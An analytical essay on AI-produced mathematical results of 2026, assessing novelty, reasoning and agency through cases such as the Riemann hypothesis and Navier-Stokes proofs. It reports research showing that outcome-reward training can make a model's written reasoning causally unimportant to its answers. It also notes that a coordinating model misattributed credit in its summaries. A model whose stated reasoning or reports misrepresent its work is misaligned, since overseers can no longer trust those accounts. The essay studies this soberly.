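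These judgements are less contradictory than they sound, because Kontorovich and Santens were talking about the theorem, while "nothing much" was about the method. Leech and colleagues report that the paper proves a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers by filtering out unwanted ones. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. "Nothing much" therefore seems too harsh, but the result does show that a theorem can astonish specialists without requiring a new kind of mathematics. Leech and colleagues also quote Frank Calegari, a number theorist, who said nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also getting the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis followed in November.

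This result is also unrepresentative of the rest of the release. OpenAI says it did not use its standard procedure to produce this result, which therefore probably took far more computing than the others.

### The exponential time hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic separately announced that their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. You have n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies every condition.

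Trying all the settings of n switches takes $2^n$ steps. Cleverer methods reduce this to $2^{\delta n}$ for some δ below 1. The hypothesis is that no method can reduce δ below some fixed positive value. Refuting it means showing that, for every positive δ, some method needs at most about $2^{\delta n}$ steps once n is large enough. At δ = 0.01, 1,000 switches would in principle need about 1,000 steps instead of $2^{1000}$, a number with 302 digits.

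That example leaves out the method's enormous overheads. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats brute force only for puzzles with more than $10^{10000}$ variables, so it has no practical use for now. The refutation also doesn't establish that P equals NP, as Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) explains. That would require a method whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and the refutation's guarantee is much weaker. The result matters because many conclusions about which computing problems are hard assumed the hypothesis.

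The complexity theorist Ryan Williams reportedly thought one part of the refutations looked radically novel. If specialists come to agree, that part would be a better example of a new method than the quasi-Riemann proof. For now, his remark is second-hand and concerns a recent result, so it is weaker evidence than Sauer's detailed account of his own trick.

Two companies reached the same refutation at about the same time, which fits a wider pattern. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) reports that three groups found very similar proofs of another conjecture almost simultaneously, at least two of them using AI, and that OpenAI and Anthropic kept reproducing each other's results. Litt also describes some autonomous results as "last mile" work, because they finish a problem after deep recent work by other people. If several models independently find the same argument, the existing literature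 probably made it fairly accessible. The argument is still new to people, but it is weaker evidence of any one model's originality.

### Counting the most-discussed problems

Individual cases can mislead because people pick the striking ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tries to measure overall progress by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four.

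Ranking by mentions is objective and hard to bias in favour of AI, but mentions don't measure difficulty or importance. A conjecture gets many mentions if it has a memorable name, belongs to a large field, or serves as an assumption in other papers, as the Riemann and exponential time hypotheses do. A single new method may also settle several related problems, which can inflate the total. Developers want famous results, so they probably aim their models at the most-mentioned problems. The 32% may therefore overstate how quickly less famous problems are being solved.

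Other rankings have different weaknesses. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare pairs of problems by importance, and warns that the result is not an expert consensus. OpenAI's October release covered 90 of the 500 problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems graded by mathematicians' opinions of their significance. These grades are closer to what we want to know, but they depend on who gives the opinions. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests counting solutions to problems on older lists, such as Hilbert's, which nobody could have designed with AI in mind, but it calls this measure crude too.

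None of these objections comes close to explaining the size of the jump. To match the old record of four problems a year, one would have to discard 30 of the 32 problems from these six months.

djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A model can search for a counterexample by trial and error, and sometimes one line of arithmetic confirms it, so a wave of counterexamples would say little about building long arguments. Among the top 300 problems, however, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The difference between a fifth and a quarter may be chance, but there is no sign of a surplus. The October release has a similar share, at 21%, although the two counts probably overlap.

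Counterexamples also differ in how hard they are to verify. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It is an explicit formula that sends points in a three-dimensional complex space to other points. The formula passes a test that, according to the conjecture, guarantees that no two points end up in the same place, yet two of them do. Anyone with a computer algebra program can check this. The unit distance counterexample is an infinite family of arrangements of points too intricate to draw, and showing that it works takes a proof as deep as those of many positive theorems.

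### Which of Boden's kinds?

Of Boden's three kinds of creativity, combination is the easiest to find in these results. The unit distance proof joined number theory to plane geometry, two other solutions applied Sauer's trick to distant problems, and the quasi-Riemann proof combined two methods. These combinations also meet her requirement of an intelligible link between the parts, because a proof has to show why they fit.

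There are also good examples of exploration, such as the Jacobian counterexample and the Hadamard matrix of order 668. This matrix is a square table of plus and minus ones with 668 rows, any two of which agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians knew exactly what they were looking for but had not found it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, found it in August, along with matrices of all the other orders below 2,000 for which none was known.

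Transformation is harder to identify, and the 2026 results offer no clear case of it so far. In mathematics, it would more likely be a new set of definitions that makes people ask different questions. One could argue that the exponential time refutations qualify, because they made possible a kind of algorithm that most researchers had ruled out. But the hypothesis was a belief about which algorithms exist, and overturning it didn't change the rules for what counts as an algorithm or a proof.

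### New theories and good questions

Many mathematicians regard that as the next step. Nicholas Williams points out in *Proofs and Prompts* that mathematicians also have to come up with good conjectures. Bessis recalls in *The fall of the theorem economy* that once he had found the right definitions for one of his projects, the rest followed more or less by itself.

Solving a listed problem doesn't show an ability to choose one. People selected the problems in OpenAI's tests, and their value came from decades of human judgement. Tao now considers promising problems, rather than solutions, the scarce resource. Proof checkers such as Lean can't supply that judgement, because they accept a valid proof whether the theorem is dull or important. This is a practical reason to expect slower progress on choosing problems than on proving theorems, since reward training depends on a reliable verifier.

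But the results don't show that models lack this ability, since a release built around existing open problems will contain solutions to them. Solving problems and building theory also overlap, because a 199-page proof requires many intermediate statements, and a person or model has to decide which are worth proving. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture generated its own useful question, whether enormous degree might be an advantage. Nobody has shown that models can generate questions whose answers matter beyond a single proof.

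Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that theorems and proofs were always the residue of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding. Taken strictly, this standard would not count any machine result as a contribution until people understood it, however original it was. The same would be true of an unread human proof, so the standard measures an idea's effect on readers rather than its novelty. The unit distance proof has already partly met this standard, because mathematicians simplified the argument and used related techniques elsewhere.

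A fair test would let models propose the questions. Researchers could mix a model's conjectures and definitions with ones by mathematicians, hide who wrote which, and record after a few years which ones specialists had worked on and what they had found. A true conjecture would score poorly if nobody found a use for it. The test would be slow, and a strong model might solve its own questions before anyone else worked on them, so the researchers would also have to judge whether the answers led to further results.

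## Does a new solution show reasoning or agency?

A program that generated random symbols until a proof checker accepted them could, with extreme luck, prove a new theorem. The program wouldn't have reasoned, and its only goal would be the one its programmer gave it. So even when a result is certainly new to people, we can't tell from its novelty alone whether the system reached it by reasoning, how much people contributed, or whether the system was pursuing a goal of its own.

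### Recalling answers or applying methods

One way to distinguish reasoning from recall is to trace an answer back to the training documents that made it likely. Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used influence functions, which estimate how much more probable an answer would have become if one document had counted slightly more in training:

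$$\text{influence}(d) \approx \nabla \log P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \log P(d).$$

Each gradient (∇) is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would make the answer, or the document d, more likely. The matrix H accounts for how sharply the training objective changes in each direction. A document has a large influence if learning it moves the parameters in the direction that makes the answer more likely.

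The researchers ranked documents containing 2.5 billion tokens by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they were mostly different for each question. For simple mathematical problems, the top documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of one kind, and they often demonstrated a method, such as a formula or code for calculating the slope of a line.

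This is good evidence that the models had learned procedures from many examples and were applying them to new numbers. The evidence is limited because the sample was a small part of the training data, H can only be approximated, and the problems were school exercises. But Roman Sauer's experience with OpenAI's October results looks similar at a much more advanced level. The model took a method from his papers and applied it to problems they didn't discuss. If reasoning includes applying a known method to a problem whose answer one doesn't know, both cases are examples of reasoning.

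### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Most leading models write a chain of thought before they answer, and it is tempting to read this text as a record of how they found the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the text short. They kept only the first k of its T tokens, made the model answer immediately, and measured $p_k$, the probability it gave to the answer it reached with the full text. Their score for causal importance is

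$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 90% before it has written anything, and this never changes. Its score is 0, because the text made no difference. If the probability stays at 10% for the first half of the text and then jumps to 90%, each cut in the first half contributes 0.53 (in bits) and the average is about 0.27.

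Yu and colleagues also measured sufficiency, meaning whether the text contains enough information to determine the answer. They deleted the answer from the text and asked another model to solve the problem twice, once with the original question and once without it. The text counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, by rewarding correct answers on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, the final score for causal importance was below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote its reasoning. In one task, which involved rearranging a grid of numbers, the answers improved while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never showed the intermediate grids.

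A second training run supports this interpretation. The researchers trained copies of the model to answer without a chain of thought. On tasks where both scores had ended up low, these copies did about as well as the ones that wrote out their reasoning. On the other tasks, the copies that wrote out their reasoning scored an average of 18 percentage points higher.

The problem was fairly easy to fix. On eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first trained the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, with the final answers removed. After reward training, accuracy was higher than without the explanations, and causal importance was about 0.4 rather than 0.05. Adding either score to the reward improved both scores without lowering accuracy.

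A low score shows that the text is a poor guide to how the model got its answer. It doesn't show that the model failed to reason, because the model may have done the necessary computation internally before it wrote the first word. A high score doesn't show that the model used the text's meaning, because cutting the text also removes computing steps, and the model may have needed only those.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, bases his case largely on that last possibility. He argues that people should not call these intermediate tokens thoughts, because the model learned to produce text that looks like reasoning, and rewards for correct answers don't require that text to mean anything. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), he and his colleagues trained models from scratch to solve mazes, using the written steps of a search algorithm. Models trained on steps from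 unrelated mazes still solved new mazes about as well as models trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better.

The best reply is that models can rely on the meaning of their reasoning text on some tasks, even if meaningless text helps on others. In Yu and colleagues' geometry problems, the reasoning listed slopes, line equations and the final intersection. Another model could recover the answer from this text, and the model that wrote it also depended on it. Both findings make sense if the text holds intermediate results that the model reads back, as a person does with written calculations. Kambhampati is right that nobody should assume this from how the text looks, but people can test for it, and the tests sometimes support it.

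These experiments also involve short answers, which a model can guess or compute internally. In a long proof, the steps are part of the answer, so a model can't settle on a 199-page proof first and add the reasoning afterward. If Lean accepts such a proof, the output contains valid reasoning, whatever happened inside the model. But readers can learn little from a finished proof about how the approach was chosen, whether a person or a model wrote it.

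### Measuring each contribution

A published result depends on a choice of problem, a prompt, a scaffold, a verifier, a search and an interpretation, and people or models can supply any of them. Researchers can measure how much one part matters by removing or replacing it while keeping the others fixed. The AlphaProof Nexus comparisons used this method. On the nine Erdős problems the system solved, the model mattered far more than the scaffold. In other cases, people's choice of search space mattered more than the search method.

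The shares measured this way don't add up to the whole. Suppose a mathematician and a model working together solve 40% of a set of problems, the model alone solves 10%, and the mathematician alone solves 2%. Removing the mathematician costs 30 points and removing the model costs 38, which makes 68 points of credit for a success rate of 40%. One standard solution, the Shapley value, averages what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

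$$\text{mathematician: } \frac{2+30}{2}=16, \qquad \text{model: } \frac{10+38}{2}=24.$$

These do add up to 40, but only because the method splits the benefit of working together equally, which is a convention.

Nobody can run this experiment properly on a famous proof after its publication, because anyone who tries again may already know the idea. In that case, the best evidence is a complete record of the work. *From Solvers to Research* recommends evaluating the whole recorded workflow, including human interventions, rather than the finished proof alone. A model's own account of the work can't replace this record. When Anthropic documented a two-day research session from August 2026, it reviewed the full logs and marked two places where the coordinating model had later misattributed something in its summaries.

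Some groups label results instead of measuring them. Google DeepMind's team proposed two scales for Aletheia. One records whether the work was mainly human, a collaboration or essentially autonomous, and the other grades its mathematical significance in five levels, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. The team also labelled Aletheia's 13 correct answers to Erdős problems, and counted only two as autonomous new solutions to a whole problem. A wiki on AI contributions to the Erdős problems similarly distinguishes solutions that AI produced alone from those it produced with people, and lists literature searches and formalisations of known proofs separately.

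It is better to rate a result's autonomy and importance on separate scales, because a model can produce a trivial result on its own or contribute to a historic one with human collaborators. But "collaboration" is a broad category that includes anything from one useful hint to years of shared work.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length his statement on how they divided the work. Alpöge says he directed the work toward combining two quite different ideas, one of them very recent, that occur together in a simplified setting. He also guided it to the right situation in which to look for an analogous argument. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

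His main example is the mathematician Stepanov's proof of an easier version of the hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. The goal is to show that a curve doesn't have too many points. Stepanov built a function that vanishes several times over at every point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times over at each point, there can be at most 100 points.

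Repeated roots are hard to imitate with whole numbers because mathematicians detect them by differentiating, and it isn't clear what it would mean to differentiate a whole number. Ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for a repeated root. Claude then proposed using √X lifts for a sum over the prime powers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this proposal to astonish other mathematicians and says there were tens of such moments.

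According to this account, Alpöge set the direction and Claude did much of the construction, including steps he hadn't foreseen. The account comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, though a mathematician also has strong reasons not to give away credit for the Riemann hypothesis. The timeline in his statement begins on 6 October with a result on Stepanov's method that OpenAI had announced and ends 41 days later, so the work built on another company's AI as well as on earlier mathematicians.

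Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He points to Alpöge's extensive guidance, to Lean, and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over many years. He is right that these were real contributions and that most fields have nothing like mathlib. But his claim about what Claude could have done alone is a guess. Testing it would have required giving Claude the same problem, tools and time without Alpöge, before the proof was public.

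The proof first appeared as 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines in total (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein compiled all the files, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and used a second, independently written program to check the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on. Alpöge had predicted that the argument would soon become much simpler, and a version of about 76,000 lines appeared five days after the announcement.

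Understanding the proof has taken longer than checking it. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages but still reduced the hypothesis to 13 statements it didn't prove. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". By contrast, experts had unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks of its release, according to *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

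In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue, much as Collas does, that code that gives people no insight isn't a real proof. Their standard, like his, is about what readers gain, so it doesn't settle whether Claude reasoned. But if insight is what mathematicians want, much of the work was still undone when Lean accepted the code.

### One agent and one prompt

OpenAI says the results it released in October involved much less guidance. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single AI agent, given a single prompt, produced almost all of the 372 results. If so, nobody corrected the model partway through or had to notice which of its ideas was promising.

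People still chose the problems and built the model, and a prompt can contain a lot of information. The prompt "look for a counterexample in number fields of growing degree" would have given away much of the unit distance proof, unlike "prove or disprove this statement", which gives away very little. OpenAI could most easily show how little help the model had by publishing the remaining prompts.

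### What people disputed about the 88-hour result

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. OpenAI's system showed that this can happen if a smooth external force acts on the fluid, a case the official rules allow.

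*Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) summarises OpenAI's description of the work. About 10,000 agents ran at the same time and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. They reached a solution after 88 hours and needed another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean. People also made important decisions. Nearly 100 agents had first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. When that work looked promising, OpenAI moved agents from other prize problems to Navier-Stokes. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect useful findings from each group of agents and pass them to others in later prompts.

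The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge had already used Claude and Codex on a related problem, showing that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster credits the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing breakdowns with rougher forces.

The two sides agree on part of what happened next but disagree about how much OpenAI knew. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It says the rumours helped prompt it to try its new model on the open ones, and that it later connected the rumours to Buckmaster and Alpöge. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that the company took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations.

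Buckmaster also asked whether the model had trained on his Codex sessions, which contained drafts of the work, though he didn't accuse the company of using them. OpenAI investigated and said that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. It added that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public. Awan concludes that there is no basis for saying OpenAI copied the work. That conclusion is fair on the public evidence, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's denial because they don't have the training data or the full logs.

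Even if the denial is accurate, the rumours may have helped. A credible report that someone has solved a problem is a reason to spend millions of dollars on it and to keep going when early attempts fail. AlphaEvolve similarly found much better sets of points after researchers told it what size was possible. Such a hint doesn't diminish the proof, but it means the system didn't choose its target unaided. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge later posted a stronger result, in November, in which the fluid breaks down with no external force.

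The three cases differ in what people supplied:

| | Navier-Stokes, September | Most October results | Riemann hypothesis, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | OpenAI, partly because of rumours | OpenAI | Alpöge |
| Guidance during the work | Staff moved agents between problems and shared findings | None after one prompt, according to OpenAI | Alpöge set the initial direction |
| Scale of the AI's work | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | One agent per result | Claude working with Alpöge for 41 days |

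The most famous results therefore involved the most human steering, probably because they were harder and people were willing to put more effort into them. This makes them poor evidence of autonomy. The October release is better evidence, even though most of its theorems are less well known.

### Choosing steps and choosing goals

A system has agency in a weak sense if it chooses its own steps towards a goal that someone else set, and in a strong sense if it also chooses the goal. A satellite navigation system has a little agency in the weak sense, since it picks a new route after a wrong turn, but the driver chooses the destination.

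The session that Anthropic documented in August shows how far the weak kind now extends. Someone asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Over 54 hours, one instance of Claude coordinated the work and did almost no mathematics itself. It wrote briefs for other instances, each with a target, earlier reports to read and usually a forecast of the outcome. It also required them to test their arguments on a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to fail, since any argument that also works for that function must contain a mistake. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 subordinate agents to vet its approaches.

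One of those agents departed from its instructions in a useful way. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) contains the transcript of the agent's three and a half hours of work. The coordinator had asked it to use a mathematical object to restrict where zeros could lie off the centre line. The agent found that this didn't work, then used the same object in reverse to obtain a different result by a method the brief hadn't suggested. The transcript omits the agent's private reasoning, so it doesn't show everything the agent considered.

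The session raised the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove lie on the centre line to at least 67.2%, but it didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic calls the improvement an unintended by-product of the original request, and says Claude offered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

This goes well beyond following a plan. Claude set goals for other agents, and one of those agents dropped its goal when a better one appeared. But all of these goals served the original request or grew out of work on it. Nearly every research paper in the training data would also lead a model to write up a finding. The session shows that a model can revise its intermediate goals, which is more than the weak sense of agency requires, but not that it picked a subject because the subject mattered to it.

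Persistence is another part of agency that people often supply. Some agents in Yao and colleagues' tests kept working only because software restarted them. The August agents worked for much longer, but a coordinator kept handing them tasks, and a person had asked for the work.

Evidence for the strong sense would have to come from a different kind of test. Researchers could give a model computing time, tools and a library but no problem, and see whether it settles on a question and returns to it over weeks. They would then have to repeat the test with differently worded instructions. If small changes in wording lead the model to a different subject each time, the goal came from the prompt. None of the mathematical results of 2026 came from a test like this. In each case above, a person or company had decided what the system should work on.
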